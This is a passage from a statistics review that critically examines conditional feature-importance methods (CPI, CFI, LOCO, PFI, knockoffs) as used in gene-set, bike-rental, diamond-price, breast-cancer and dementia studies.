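Watson and Wright's second analysis used activity measurements for 13,064 genes in each of 94 breast tumour samples. They trained a random forest of 10,000 trees to predict whether a tumour was basal-like, an especially aggressive subtype. They then computed a group CPI for each of 2,609 published gene sets with at least 25 measured genes. They used cross-entropy as the loss and predicted each tumour's subtype using only the trees that had not trained on it.

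At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, the CPI flagged 660 gene sets, compared with 137 for GSEA and 74 for CAMERA, two standard enrichment tests. Watson and Wright call this result especially notable because a conditional test should in theory have less power when the genes in a set correlate with genes outside it.

A larger count shows better detection only if the additional sets are genuine. About 33 of the 660 should be false if the p-values are valid, but that is the very point in doubt. The biology gives some support, since the highest-scoring set consists of genes that are more active in basal-like breast tumours. However, the CPI flagged the most relevant kinds of set only moderately more often than the rest:

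| Gene sets | Tested | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,609 | 660 | 25% |
| From breast cancer research | 73 | 24 | 33% |
| Indicative of basal-like tumours | 13 | 6 | 46% |

A method that flagged a quarter of all sets at random would find about 18 of the 73 and 3 of the 13. It would find 24 or more of the 73 about 9 per cent of the time, and 6 or more of the 13 about 8 per cent. Watson and Wright do not give the same breakdown for GSEA and CAMERA, so their comparison does not show whether the CPI found more of the relevant sets or more sets overall.

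They also write that almost all the top results come from cancer studies or other biologically relevant research. The top 50 include sets from studies of dental caries, Alzheimer's disease and ageing kidneys. These sets may well contain genes that matter in tumours too, such as those involved in inflammation or cell division, but by that standard almost any result would count as plausible.

Errors in the sampler could explain part of the large count. The 13,064 genes form about 85 million pairs, and 94 samples are far too few to estimate their correlations accurately. A common remedy is to shrink the estimates towards zero, but the knockoffs then fit the remaining genes less well than the originals do. Replacing a gene set with knockoffs becomes more like shuffling it, so a null set can get a positive score. Even exact knockoffs can make a group's score too high or too low if they are built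 gene by gene. The losses are also not independent, because each tumour helps train the trees that predict the others.

GSEA and CAMERA also test a different hypothesis from the CPI. They test whether the genes in a set are more strongly related to the outcome than other genes are. If thousands of genes differ between tumour subtypes, a set may carry plenty of information about the subtype without standing out. A set may also stand out even though the remaining genes carry all the same information. Neither null hypothesis implies the other, so there is no general reason to expect the CPI to flag fewer sets.

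Artificial gene sets would have been a better check. Watson and Wright could have generated new genes as noisy functions of the real ones, without using the tumour subtype, and counted how many sets of these genes the CPI flagged.

### Features that determine one another

One bike rental dataset includes a feature that we know is null because other features determine it. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the number of rentals on each of 731 days from 12 features. The forest explained 90 per cent of the variance in the test data. They report that temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 were among the six most important features under both PFI and LOCO, but in different orders.

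The rankings may differ because the features share information. Shuffling temperature assigns freezing weather to some summer days, which distorts the forest's predictions, while a forest retrained without temperature can use season and month instead.

Ewald and colleagues conclude from LOCO that at least weather type, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated with rentals given all the other features. (This list omits humidity and the day count, the number of days since the start of 2011, both of which they earlier placed in LOCO's top six.) The conclusion cannot be strictly correct for season, month and weekday. The day count determines the date, and the date determines all three, so they add no information to the day count and are null features.

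Their positive LOCO scores probably reflect a limitation of the learner. A forest would need a separate split for almost every day to recover the weekday from the day count. As in the earlier example with X₂², the model without the feature is not optimal, so LOCO can be positive for a null feature. The scores are still useful for choosing a forest's inputs, because they show that the weekday helps when it has its own column.

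The CPI would also be hard to estimate on these data. The date determines the weekday, so an exact knockoff of the weekday would equal the original and give a score of zero. But a sampler that treats the day count as an ordinary number would produce weekdays that contradict the date. The estimated CPI could then be positive for much the same reason as LOCO.

In 2025, Blesch and colleagues compared PFI with CFI on 8,645 hourly records of bike rentals, drawing the substitutes from an adversarial random forest. Over 50 repetitions, the importance of hour, temperature and humidity was considerably lower under CFI, but that of workday (whether the day is a working day) barely changed. They consider this plausible because neither the weather nor the season determines whether people have to work. This argument would fail if the model also included the day of the week, which almost determines whether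 a day is a working day.

The paper also varies the conditioning set. Conditioning on season alone greatly reduced the importance of temperature, as expected. Conditioning on workday alone increased the importance of both hour and temperature, which the paper attributes to interactions with workday. But an interaction cannot explain the increase for hour. Working days and holidays have the same 24 hours, so drawing an hour given the type of day is practically the same as drawing from all the hours, and the exact score should hardly differ from PFI, whatever the model does with the two features. Sampler error or random variation is a more likely explanation.

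Blesch and colleagues' 2022 paper has a similar example with diamond prices. They selected 4,463 almost perfectly round stones, whose weight in carats is approximately length × width × depth × 0.0061. With a random forest, they found carat and the three dimensions important using PFI. Using CPI with sequential knockoffs, they instead found carat, colour and clarity important, as they did with LOCO and with shuffling within subgroups. They explain that carat captures the information in the three dimensions.

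This explains the low scores of the dimensions but not the high score of carat. By the same formula, the three dimensions nearly determine carat, so carat should also have a low conditional score unless prices depend on small deviations from the formula. Part of carat's score may come from the sampler, which predicts carat by linear regression and so cannot reproduce a product exactly. LOCO does not use this sampler, but a forest without carat also cannot easily reconstruct the product from separate splits on length, width and depth. The methods may therefore agree on carat because they all approximate the formula imperfectly.

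### A planted null feature

Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial null feature to the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe cells from 569 breast lumps with 30 numerical features and record whether each lump was malignant. The new feature was a function of the original features plus independent noise. It was null because it contained no information about the diagnosis that the original features lacked. They varied the noise to control how strongly the feature correlated with the others. The model combined a lasso, gradient boosting, a random forest and a neural network.

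They tested CFI rather than the CPI, using their regression sampler. At every level of correlation, CFI gave the planted feature a score near zero, while LOCO's scores varied more. The plain t-test flagged the feature too often with both methods. The Wilcoxon test with CFI controlled the error rate and flagged the most original features. Tests with an added correction term were so strict that they flagged none.

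Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute the t-test's failure to the score's vanishing variance, but as explained earlier, small differences alone do not invalidate a t-test. A bad sampler could invalidate it, but would probably have disrupted the Wilcoxon test too, since both tests used the same substitutes. A few large differences among many tiny ones would fit the result better, because they affect a t-test more than a test based on ranks.

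The experiment is a fairly easy test of the sampler because the planted feature is a function of the others plus independent noise, which is the structure the sampler assumes. Real cell measurements may not have that structure. The experiment therefore cannot show how many of the flagged original features are false positives, so flagging more of them does not necessarily indicate greater power. It also does not test knockoffs, which require a model of all the features together.

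The same check gave similar results on four other data sets, which cover wine quality, diabetes and Californian house prices. PFI also stayed close to zero for the planted feature, except in neural networks when the correlation was high. This fits the simulations, where correlation made PFI misleading only when the model gave weight to the null feature.

### Recent applied studies

Conditional scores compete with older measures that come with popular software. Wallace, Mentch and colleagues (2023), in *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*, complain that applied research still relies on the importance scores built into random forests, despite their bias towards correlated features. They discuss knockoff importance, using stroke prediction as their example. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023), a study of survival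 after organ transplants, finds Watson and Wright's test of limited use because its results do not refer to the forest's own importance scores. Software for conditional scores has become easier to obtain only gradually. Version 1.0.0 of Burk and colleagues' package appeared on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, on 30 January 2026.

*Exploring the neuromagnetic signatures of cognitive decline*, a 2025 study of dementia, applies conditional permutation importance, which it abbreviates as CPI, to magnetic signals from the brains of people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The method predicts each input from the others by ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, then shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. The researchers measured the rise in log loss over 500 shuffles in each cross-validation split.

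They write that this isolates the information that a variable does not share with the others. That is fair if the ridge regression is accurate, but shrinkage leaves some shared information in the prediction errors. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a coefficient of 1 in a correct linear model has a CFI of 0.38 under squared error. The score rises to 0.40 if ridge regression shrinks the slope between the features from 0.9 to 0.8, and to 0.70 if it shrinks the slope to 0.5. The effect on the brain study depends on how much its regressions shrank the coefficients.

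The researchers also divided the average score across splits by its standard deviation across splits and called the result a "pseudo t-statistic". The "pseudo" is justified because an ordinary t-statistic divides by the standard error and because, as the researchers acknowledge, the splits are not independent. The number can help rank the inputs, but readers can't use a t-distribution to get a p-value from it.

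*What does a good day look like?* (2026) applies unconditional and conditional forest importance to the American Time Use Survey to find the activities that best predict whether someone had a better day than usual. It computes both scores by shuffling, without knockoffs. The study compares unconditional importance to a simple correlation with the outcome and conditional importance to a regression coefficient.

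The exact calculations support different comparisons. In a correct linear model with standardized features, PFI depends only on the regression coefficient, so a null feature can correlate strongly with the outcome and still have a PFI of zero. The conditional score also depends on how much of the feature's variance the other features don't explain. The closest regression measure is the squared semipartial correlation, which is the share of the outcome's variance that only this feature explains. The study's wording is too general, although PFI may behave more like a simple correlation in a forest, because trees also split on features that merely correlate with useful ones.

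The study selected important activities with a rule proposed by Strobl and colleagues. The rule takes the size of the most negative score as a measure of chance variation and keeps every feature with a positive score larger than that. If all the relevant features score above zero and the signs of the null scores are like independent coin tosses, the rule keeps at least one null feature whenever the null score furthest from zero is positive, which happens half the time. With many null features, it keeps about one on average. This is acceptable for choosing activities to examine further, but it is not a significance test at the usual 5 per cent level. The study also computed the scores on the training set. Unless the software scored each case using only trees that had not seen it, overfitting could raise the scores of null features and make the rule less reliable.

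*NLCD* (2026), a method for finding causal relations among genes, bases its conditional score on the idea of the CPI but does not use the loss. A model predicts one gene's activity from a genetic variant and a second gene's activity. For each case, the method changes the variant in the model's input and records how much the prediction changes. It multiplies the change in prediction by the probability of the less likely variant given the second gene's activity, so implausible combinations receive little weight.

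This score measures how much the variant changes the model's predictions on realistic inputs, not how much it improves them. Such a score would detect the use of age in the employer's model, where the CPI is zero. But a positive score does not by itself establish conditional dependence, because noise in the training data can make a model respond to a null feature. The score cannot distinguish that response from a useful one because it does not compare predictions with outcomes.
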